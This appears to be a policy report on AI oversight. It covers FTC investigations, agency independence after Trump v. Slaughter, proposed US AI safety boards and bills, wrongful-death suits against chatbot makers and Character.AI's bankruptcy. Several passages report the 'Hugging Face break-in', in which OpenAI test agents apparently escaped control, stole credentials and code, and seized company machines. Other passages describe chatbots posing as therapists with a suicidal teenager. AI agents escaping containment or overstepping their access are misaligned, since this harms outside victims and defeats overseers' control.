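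The Commission appoints the panel's members for renewable two-year terms and publishes their declarations of interest on its page about the panel. One member, Hjalmar Wijk of METR, knows the evidence from the break-in better than almost anyone outside OpenAI, but METR relies on AI companies for access. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. The Commission's page doesn't mention any alert.

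### The case for a political enforcer

An independent agency would have legal problems of its own. Since *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), the EU's courts have limited how much discretion the EU can give to agencies. Deciding that a model is too dangerous to sell involves weighing safety against economic and scientific benefits, which is the kind of broad judgement those limits were meant to keep with the institutions named in the treaties. The courts have since relaxed the rule somewhat, but a new agency's first large decision would probably lead to a legal challenge to the agency's right to exist as well as to the decision.

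The Commission also has a record of acting against large American companies from within the same political structure. It fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 for abusing the dominance of its Android operating system, and the General Court upheld most of the fine. A small agency might find it harder to impose such a fine on a company with Washington's support. Formal independence doesn't guarantee vigorous enforcement either. Ireland's data protection regulator is independent by law, yet critics complained for years that it was too slow in dealing with the technology companies based there.

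As a political enforcer, the Commission also answers to the European Parliament. The figures on the AI Office's staff are public because Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the Parliament, asked whether the Office could do its job and Virkkunen had to reply. The Parliament can also dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, though it is unlikely to do that over one AI case. Its everyday questions are more useful, but they work best when members know what to ask. The argument for keeping enforcement in the Commission would be stronger if the Commission had to publish its reasons for closing an inquiry as well as for imposing a fine.

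## US federal oversight and the proposed AI boards

No federal agency in the United States has powers over AI models like those of the EU's AI Office. The closest to a national enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and protects consumers across most of the economy. It began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. The investigation became public on 30 September, amid scrutiny of security incidents that had recently come to light (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Two weeks later, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

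The demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It said people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but didn't name them.

The FTC can ask a federal judge to enforce these demands if a company refuses. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stricter rules for the AI industry, points out that Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the agency run wide-ranging studies of an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose. In 2025 the FTC used this power to question seven companies about companion chatbots. In a similar study, it could ask all the leading laboratories, including those that have admitted nothing, how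 they isolate their agents during tests.

### What "unfair or deceptive" covers

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC could compare what OpenAI and Anthropic told customers about secure testing with their internal records, but it would have to show that customers cared about those claims when choosing a chatbot.

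The FTC can challenge a business practice as unfair even if nobody lied. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), an appeals court let the agency use this test against a hotel group whose weak computer security had allegedly let hackers steal guests' card details.

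The Hugging Face break-in meets some of these conditions. OpenAI did not deceive customers by losing control of its agents, but the people who use Hugging Face could not have avoided the attack. The FTC would have difficulty showing substantial injury to consumers, because the agents took credentials and four private collections of code from a company, and it would need to connect that to harm, or likely harm, to members of the public. It would have even more difficulty with agents that took over OpenAI's own machines. A safety regulator might want to know about a reckless test that hurt nobody outside the company, but consumer protection law is poorly suited to such a case.

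The FTC also has weak remedies. It generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. It must first obtain an order, and can seek penalties only if the company breaks it. In 2021 the Supreme Court closed the route the agency had most often used to win refunds for consumers. The FTC's orders, like the injunction California wants, must be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a reasonable data security programme, because the order didn't specify clearly enough what the laboratory had to do.

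### Who can dismiss a commissioner

The FTC typically has five commissioners, three from the president's party and two from the other, as the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC* explains. By law, the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Franklin Roosevelt nevertheless dismissed Commissioner William Humphrey in 1933 over policy differences. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Supreme Court sided with the executor in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), and Congress later created many other agencies with similar protections.

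In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct, writing only that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. The ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a wider campaign to replace the leaders of independent agencies with loyalists. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts ruled for her because of the 1935 precedent.

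On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to a single president, so anyone who exercises it on the president's behalf must answer to the president and be removable at will. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and the Court considered all of these executive acts. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld the protections against removal for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". The dissenting justices asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule.

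An AI agency has no such tradition. If Congress created one that could license models, write safety rules or take companies to court, the president could almost certainly dismiss its leaders at will, whatever terms of office the statute set. It is less clear whether the president could do the same with a board that only investigates and makes recommendations. The Court declined to define the limits of executive power, but it held that an agency exercises such power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties". Issuing a subpoena to an AI company might count as exercising that power.

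Congress still has some ways to protect a board. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring Senate confirmation of members, a quorum for decisions, or a majority large enough that at least one member from the minority party has to agree. These rules can limit a president's control over an agency, but they can't make the agency act. In January 2025 Trump dismissed three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews government surveillance, leaving it with too few members to function fully. A president could likewise keep an AI board from acting by dismissing enough members to leave it without a quorum.

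### Elections and favours

Supporters of the ruling think it makes agencies more accountable. Smith (2026), writing on *Trump v. Slaughter* for the conservative Daily Signal, stresses that the Constitution gives the removal power to any president, not just Trump. Voters can't dismiss a commissioner, but if an agency blocks a useful model or lets a dangerous one through, they can punish the president who controls it. In Bovens's terms, the officials answer to the president, who answers to the public. A new president can also remove regulators who have grown too close to the industry.

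This works only if voters know what happened and care about it more than everything else at stake in an election. A dropped investigation usually leaves voters little to see. Trump also can't run for a third term, though his party's candidates may lose votes over his decisions.

The opposing worry is that a president can protect friendly companies or go after unfriendly ones. In December 2025 the FTC cited the president's plan for promoting AI when it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews. The cancellation wasn't necessarily a favour, since the Republican commissioners had opposed the order from the start, but it shows how quickly enforcement can follow a president's policy.

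Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi thinks the administration's focus on the company appears to confirm this. The evidence is thin, because companies list every plausible risk in such filings and the FTC has also subpoenaed OpenAI. Commissioners from the minority party could once see the agency's files, vote against a case and publish their reasons, which gave outsiders a better way to check. Slaughter told NPR that preserving the agency's independence was vital, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

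### How the NTSB investigates accidents

Advocates of an AI safety board often cite the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. The president appoints its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board inside the Department of Transportation in 1967, then made it independent in 1974 so that it could criticise the department freely. The board often has to ask whether a regulator should have prevented an accident. In 1972, an American Airlines DC-10 lost a cargo door in flight but landed safely. The board recommended changes to the door, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft, let the manufacturer make improvements without a binding order. Two years later, another DC-10 lost a cargo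 door and crashed near Paris, killing all 346 people on board.

The NTSB can subpoena documents and witnesses and take custody of wreckage and flight recorders. It also decides what to examine, unlike the outside researchers at OpenAI.

The National Transportation Safety Board needs companies' help to investigate air accidents, because the people who built an aircraft know it best. Manufacturers, airlines and unions can join an investigation as "parties" and send technical staff, but not lawyers or insurers. The board's own staff write the analysis. In a 1999 study, the research organisation RAND warned that parties expecting lawsuits have reason to steer an investigation away from their own mistakes. The board can discipline parties, as it did in June 2024 when it cut off Boeing's access to information about a panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX, because the company had shared unpublished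 details with journalists.

The NTSB looks for the probable cause of an accident but doesn't decide who is legally liable. Federal law bars anyone from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Both rules are meant to make engineers more willing to explain what went wrong and to keep investigators from becoming witnesses for one side. They don't give the company immunity. Courts can admit the investigators' factual reports, and victims can still obtain the company's documents through discovery.

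The board has no power to order changes. When it makes a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must reply within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. Separating investigation from rulemaking means investigators don't have to defend rules they wrote themselves, but the DC-10 case shows what can happen when a regulator ignores their recommendations.

An AI version of the NTSB would need compulsory incident reports to know what to investigate. A plane crash is hard to hide, but an AI company may be the only one to know that its agents escaped. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, notes that no system yet tracks the harm AI causes, so existing reports give only a minimum. The board would also need companies to preserve their logs, since they can delete or overwrite them. And it couldn't rely on the NTSB's protections from dismissal.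 Trump removed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in 2025, even though the law allowed removal only for the same reasons as at the FTC.

### The board that lost its members

The United States has tried a similar board for computer security. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security ran it. Its members came from government and private companies, and those with a conflict of interest had to step aside.

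Its best-known report, from 2024, was about a group linked to China that had broken into Microsoft's email service and read senior American officials' messages. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had said publicly that it knew how the hackers had probably obtained a crucial digital key, but it had no evidence for that explanation. It corrected the statement only after the board questioned it repeatedly.

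The board achieved this without subpoena power. Microsoft cooperated, but a company with more to hide, or with less business from the federal government, might not have. The department asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it subpoena power, but Congress didn't.

In January 2025, on the new administration's first day, the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees. This stopped the review board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. No law required the government to let the board finish, replace its members or publish what they had found. The companies under review benefited, but because the order covered many committees, it doesn't show that they had asked for it or that anyone wanted to protect them.

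### What Congress is considering

The Hugging Face break-in prompted several federal bills, though some legislative work had begun earlier. One argument for a statute is that without one, the government improvises. The Institute for Law & AI (2026) criticises a case in which the federal government apparently used powers never designed for frontier AI against an AI company and gave it no due process.

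In September, Democratic senators Brian Schatz, Mark Warner and Andy Kim tried to force a vote on a bill to create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department. The bill would require companies to share new models with the federal government before releasing them to the public, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026). Two months later, a bipartisan group proposed a cyber and AI review board amid a series of technology outages, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The sponsors also want safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use.

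The two boards have different purposes. Access before release helps the government find dangers in a product, but it wouldn't have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A review board could examine such an accident afterwards if it had the power to compel evidence about unreleased models. Congress could give one body both jobs, but that body might have to investigate an accident involving a model it had already examined. The NTSB avoids this conflict by leaving approvals to the FAA.

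A safety board under Commerce would also be less independent than the NTSB. It would normally depend on the department for money and staff, and the president can dismiss the department's secretary at will. Commerce also promotes exports of American AI. A secretary who disliked an investigation could cut its funding without dismissing anyone. A better protected board would have its own line in the federal budget and a legal duty to publish its findings by a deadline, with redactions for security. The review board would also be better protected under a statute than its predecessor was under an executive order, but only if the statute required the government to keep it staffed and let it publish. Those duties matter more after *Slaughter*, because Congress can impose them without limiting the president's power to dismiss officials.

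Warner had proposed a different board in July. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises the bill, which would place the board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. Companies would also have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) their model weights at least 21 days before release. A company that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. After ten days, it would owe at least $1 million, which is SB 53's maximum for one violation.

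The bill (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) also defines a safety incident much more broadly than California does, covering any event that materially increases the risk of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment. The Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify, since the definition doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. But reporting would be voluntary, according to a summary from Warner's office, so OpenAI could have chosen not to report it.

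The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed in the House in July, would make reporting compulsory instead. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, including the reference to a model "evading control" of its developer. If a federal official read the rules as narrowly as California's official did, an incident like the break-in might not have to be reported either.

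Other proposals would give the government more direct control. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu) sets out a plan that includes a duty to preserve evidence, which an accident investigator would need. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators, and *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) covers the proposal for a new department.

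| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Secure A.I. Development Act (July) | Risk board within NIST; NSA for access to models | Access before release; fines of at least $100,000 a day |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | An under secretary | Compulsory incident reports; penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Schatz, Warner and Kim bill (September) | Safety board under the Commerce Department | Access to new models before public release |
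| Senate negotiators' draft (September) | Federal government | Duty of care for companies; power to block unsafe models |
| Sanders bill (September) | Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence | Permanent ban on superintelligence; policing of the industry |
| Lieu's "kill switch" bill | Regulators, with reports to Homeland Security | Preserved model weights and records; limits on a model, up to a shutdown |

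Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that congressional sources thought only one bill had a chance of passing before 2027, the one from Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. In November, 26 members of the House formed a caucus on AI safety. Seven are Republicans, which *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) describes as notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Democrats take the majority in January, and *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that the industry group Chamber of Progress hopes they will pay more attention to consumer protection.

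### One national rule

Several of these proposals would also stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, an override known as federal pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. A president can't repeal state laws, but in December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that threatened to withhold federal funds from states over their AI laws. Schatz and other Democratic senators proposed the GUARDRAILS Act to block the order, according to Maui Now.

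In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Their narrower FRONTIER Act would override state law on three functions and leave states free to regulate how people use AI, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws, but those laws remain in force for now.

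The White House argues that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for people who have no vote there. The federal government also has better intelligence about foreign hackers and weapons than any state can get. The conflict between state laws is still fairly mild, because New York and Illinois largely copied California. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the state bills that became law were the more modest ones, which mirror what companies already do.

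Opponents mostly object to removing state laws before a federal system works. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the June draft relies on tests, measurements and certified assessors that don't yet exist. Congress can suspend state laws in a day, but the federal system will take years to build, so companies might face neither in the meantime. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, asked Congress to set a federal minimum that states could exceed.

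Who enforces a federal AI law may matter more than its wording. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the June draft with state laws, and many of the draft's requirements are similar to theirs. But a president can now dismiss the FTC's commissioners and has long been able to dismiss the US attorney general, while state attorneys general, such as California's and Florida's, are beyond a president's power to dismiss. If Congress ended state enforcement, a company on good terms with the White House would have much less to fear from an investigation.

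Congress could set one national rule and still let states enforce it. It did so in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which overrides inconsistent state laws but lets state attorneys general sue companies in federal court for breaking the federal rules. They must normally notify the FTC first, and they can't sue a defendant for the same violation while an FTC case against it is pending. An AI law would need to deal with that last restriction, or a weak federal case could block a stronger state one.

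## Families' lawsuits over chatbot harm

A family that has lost a child can sue an AI company without waiting for a regulator or an attorney general to act. Megan Garcia, a lawyer, says she was the first person in the United States to sue an AI company for wrongful death over a suicide. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died in February 2024, aged 14, after using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, for ten months. In October 2024 she sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, in a federal court in Florida. She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which both men had left and since rejoined.

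Megan Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that chatbots on the app had posed as a romantic partner and as a licensed psychotherapist (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). When Sewell confided suicidal thoughts, she said, the chatbot never told him to talk to a human who could help.

### What a family has to prove

In a negligence case, the plaintiff must prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it fell short of that duty, and that this caused damage. In a product liability case, the plaintiff must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, so the company can be liable even if it was careful.

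Character Technologies asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. In ruling on such a request, a judge assumes the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway's order of 21 May 2025, which Garcia attached to her testimony, let most of the claims proceed.

The company argued that it owed Sewell no duty because it had no special relationship with him, such as a hospital has with a patient in its custody. Conway agreed that Garcia had shown no such relationship. She still found that the defendants owed a duty, because they had allegedly released an app they knew carried risks and were in a position to control those risks.

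The company also said that its app was a service, not a product. American courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, for example in suits that blamed a death on the game Dungeons & Dragons. But a Florida court had allowed a product claim against the ride-hailing company Lyft over an app that allegedly distracted a driver. Conway likewise let Garcia bring product claims over the app's design, including its failure to confirm users' ages, its lack of reporting tools and its characters' human mannerisms, but not over the ideas the characters expressed.

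The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction nonsensical, because no one can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is reasonable for the human mannerisms, which consist largely of words, but weaker for the missing reporting tools. He also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, since the First Amendment bars the government from requiring them. A month after Conway's order, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, which weakens that argument at least for sexual content.

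### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

The defendants all argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case because users have a right to receive the characters' output. Conway let the company rely on its users' rights but was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media, both of which the Constitution protects, but had not explained how the app resembled them. She also drew on a Supreme Court justice's question about whether a person makes an expressive choice when an AI model selects what to remove from a website.

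Goldman thinks Conway was plainly wrong, since stringing words together is what speech means. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. Conway left open the possibility of changing her mind once she had seen evidence. No appeals court reviewed the order before the parties settled, and other judges don't have to follow it.

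### Why causation is hard

The ruling had only assumed that Character.AI caused the death of Garcia's son, and she still had to prove it. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant could have foreseen it. A plaintiff must also show that the death probably wouldn't have happened without the defect.

The evidence in Sewell's case supports both sides. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without one of the characters, and according to the complaint his mental health declined after he began using the app. But a therapist who didn't know about Character.AI had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. A jury could have read the character's reply in their last exchange as encouragement or as part of the story.

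A family must also show that the particular defect contributed to the harm. Until August 2024 the app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. An age check based on that rating would have let Garcia's 14-year-old son in, so she would have needed to show that a safe app would have excluded him or treated him differently.

Statistics can help only if the effect is large. Let *r* be the risk of suicide among people who use a chatbot with some feature, divided by the risk among similar people who use one without it. The share of deaths among the first group that the feature explains is

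(r − 1) / r.

If the feature raises the risk by half, *r* is 1.5 and the share is one third. Any one of those deaths would probably have happened anyway, so a family relying on the statistic alone would lose. The feature must more than double the risk to be the more likely explanation, a test American courts have often applied in suits over drugs and chemicals. There is no accepted figure for *r* for chatbots, and the companies hold much of the data needed to estimate one.

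Families have an unusual kind of evidence because chatbot conversations are saved. In another case, a father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. A transcript shows what the chatbot wrote and when, though a jury still has to decide what effect it had. Experts could also test how a version with better safeguards would have replied, if the company has kept the original model.

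Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that autonomous AI makes causation even harder to prove, because a system that plans its own actions obscures the human choices behind them. They suggest that courts examine features such as the system's safety architecture as evidence of how careful its makers were. In their main example, an AI agent creates other agents to gather data, and those agents break the law without anyone telling them to. This example is closer to the Hugging Face break-in than to Garcia's case, in which one company designed the app and the uncertainty is about its effect on one boy.

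### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively, failed to warn users, was negligent and broke California's Unfair Competition Law. The family says ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach" (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). They also accuse OpenAI of rushing the model's safety tests to release it sooner.

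OpenAI denies that its product was responsible. In its answer to the lawsuit, filed in November 2025, it said that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use. Those terms require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid users from bypassing the safeguards.

The history of suicidal thoughts is a serious argument about causation. The argument based on the terms of use is weaker, because under California law manufacturers are expected to plan for foreseeable misuse, and teenagers often ignore such terms. The 100 warnings could help either side, because they suggest that the safeguards worked but also that the system repeatedly detected a danger and kept the conversation going. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long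 conversations.

Other families have since sued. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents some of them, announced three more suits in October 2026. By December, the court in San Francisco had 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination lets one judge settle shared questions and families share the cost of obtaining documents, but each family must still prove what happened to its own relative. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

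### What discovery finds and a settlement hides

To prove a defect, a family's lawyers need to know what the company's tests found, what its engineers warned about and why it released the product anyway. They can learn this through discovery. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, Garcia expected discovery to show that Character Technologies had misrepresented the app's safety in order to reach children.

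Much of what lawyers obtain this way stays confidential. Garcia told the senators that her lawyers had read the messages her son wrote in the minutes before his death, but that she hadn't been allowed to because the company claimed they were trade secrets. Judges often permit such restrictions early in a case to avoid arguments over each document. The important ones usually become public at trial.

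In January 2026, Garcia settled with Character Technologies, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The filings contained no admission of liability. They also didn't disclose the terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, as JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

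A family has good reasons to accept such an offer. It gets money without risking a loss at trial or on appeal, and it avoids cross-examination about its child's mental health and its own parenting. Character Technologies went bankrupt nine months later, so a family that had held out for a verdict might have collected nothing from the company.

When a company settles a lawsuit confidentially, there is no trial, so the public doesn't see the documents or hear the testimony, and no court decides whether the app was defective. Other families can't tell what a similar claim is worth. In Bovens's terms, the company faces a consequence, but only the people it has paid hear the explanation it had to give.

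A settlement doesn't have to be secret. When Minnesota settled with the tobacco industry in 1998, the companies had to open millions of pages of internal documents to the public. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act voids agreements that conceal a public hazard and lets journalists challenge them. But the act only protects access to information about the hazard, and someone has to suspect that an agreement conceals one before they can challenge it.

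Garcia's suit may still have changed the product. In October 2025, as lawsuits mounted, Character Technologies said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats. The FTC was also investigating companion chatbots by then, so the change can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits against a company. People with injury claims are usually paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, and a buyer normally takes the business free of old claims.

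A firm called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the Character.ai platform with a bid of just over $32 million, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Only $24.7 million of the larger bid was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Together, the two bids offered $44.7 million in cash for all the creditors, and a single large jury verdict could exceed that.

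Two years earlier, Google had made a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's technology and rehire its founders. Garcia alleged that the deal left "a shell of a company". The auction prices are consistent with her allegation, but they don't show that anyone meant to put money out of victims' reach, since a start-up can lose its value for many reasons.

Google can still pay damages. Conway let Garcia argue that Google was liable for supplying a component of the app, and for helping Character Technologies while knowing that its product was defective. Goldman warns that such liability could stop developers from letting other companies build on their models. It would also give developers a reason to check what those companies do. Google couldn't easily use its former partner's bankruptcy to avoid liability, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a bankruptcy plan can't release third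 parties from victims' claims without the victims' consent.

Users' private conversations were part of the sale. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the records covered more than 21 million American accounts and included internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. Smirks and Pangs was formed the day before the company chose it as the initial bidder, and the company asked the court to keep its financial backer secret. In *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, Faisal (2026) identifies the owner as Octave Fund I, a venture fund.

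The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked for an independent ombudsman to advise on the user data. The judge encouraged Character.AI to consider one but didn't require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The company said its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. The draft sale contract left out all nine conditions proposed by state attorneys general (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

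By late November, 42 attorneys general had opposed the terms of the sale. On 2 December the company said that no accounts or data of users under 18 would go to the buyer. This met one of the states' main demands, but it may not protect chats that adults wrote as children. It also does not settle what will happen to the excluded records, which a family might need as evidence. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

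### When a company can't pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court might award. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is

0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million.

But the firm can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most

0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million.

Victims or taxpayers bear the other $490 million. Suppose that $100 million of safety work would cut the chance of disaster to 0.1%. The work would reduce the expected damage by $450 million, so it is well worth doing. But it would save the firm only $9 million, so a firm that looked only at its own losses wouldn't do it.

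The leading AI developers are worth far more than $1 billion, but much of that value reflects investors' hopes, which a disaster could destroy on the same day it created the claims.

Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, but the rule wouldn't increase what a bankrupt company could pay them.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for near misses, so that companies pay for a risk while they still can. If one $50 billion disaster occurs for every thousand smaller accidents of the same kind, a company would owe an extra $50 million for each small accident. But no one knows the real ratio for AI, and the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, so a court probably couldn't add $50 million to a $1 million loss. The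 proposal also depends on someone with a loss choosing to sue. After the Hugging Face break-in, which was such a near miss, the victim's new owner had commercial reasons not to sue.

### Would insurers make AI safer?

Lawmakers could require AI companies to carry insurance, as most countries require of drivers, so that there would be money to compensate victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) examines whether this would also prevent accidents. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, though he says it didn't fund the research.

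Insurance can make a company less careful because the insurer pays for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter this by charging risky customers more, inspecting them, making them pay part of each loss, or refusing to cover them. Insurance improves safety only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard.

In the example above, full insurance at a fair price would cost the firm $500 million before the safety work and $50 million after it. The firm would save $450 million by spending $100 million, so it would do the work. If the insurer couldn't tell whether the firm had done it, the price would stay the same and the firm would again have no reason to do the work.

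Insurers sometimes fail at this, and Trout cites research showing that some have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking and the hiding of information. He thinks insurers can help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, where customers put little pressure on the company. He expects them to help less with ordinary product accidents, because buyers already punish unsafe products. That reasoning doesn't fit companion chatbots well, since Garcia says she didn't know how dangerous the app was until after her son's death.

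Trout recommends requiring only a few major developers to carry insurance, and only for catastrophes. Ideally, one specialised insurer would provide it, possibly a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. He would not let a company meet the requirement through an insurer that it owns and that covers only that company. He thinks a broad requirement covering routine risks would be worse, and he doubts that the market will create the specialised insurer without help.

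A mutual insurer would have reason to inspect its members, because each would help pay for the others' disasters. But AI companies would own the insurer inspecting them, and they might agree to keep its standards low. An insurer would also have few past losses to base its prices on, and might not be able to raise $50 billion. If it covered only the first $5 billion, the fair price would be $50 million, a tenth of the expected damage. Compulsory insurance would probably improve safety somewhat if the insurer could inspect laboratories and refuse cover, but it might reduce safety if companies could buy a policy by filling in a form.

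### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU has made claims like Garcia's easier to bring. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law, so victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait.

The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software that its makers supply outside commercial activity. Liability is strict and can cover medically recognised damage to mental health. The maker of a defective component can be liable too.

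European courts generally lack anything as broad as American discovery. Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.

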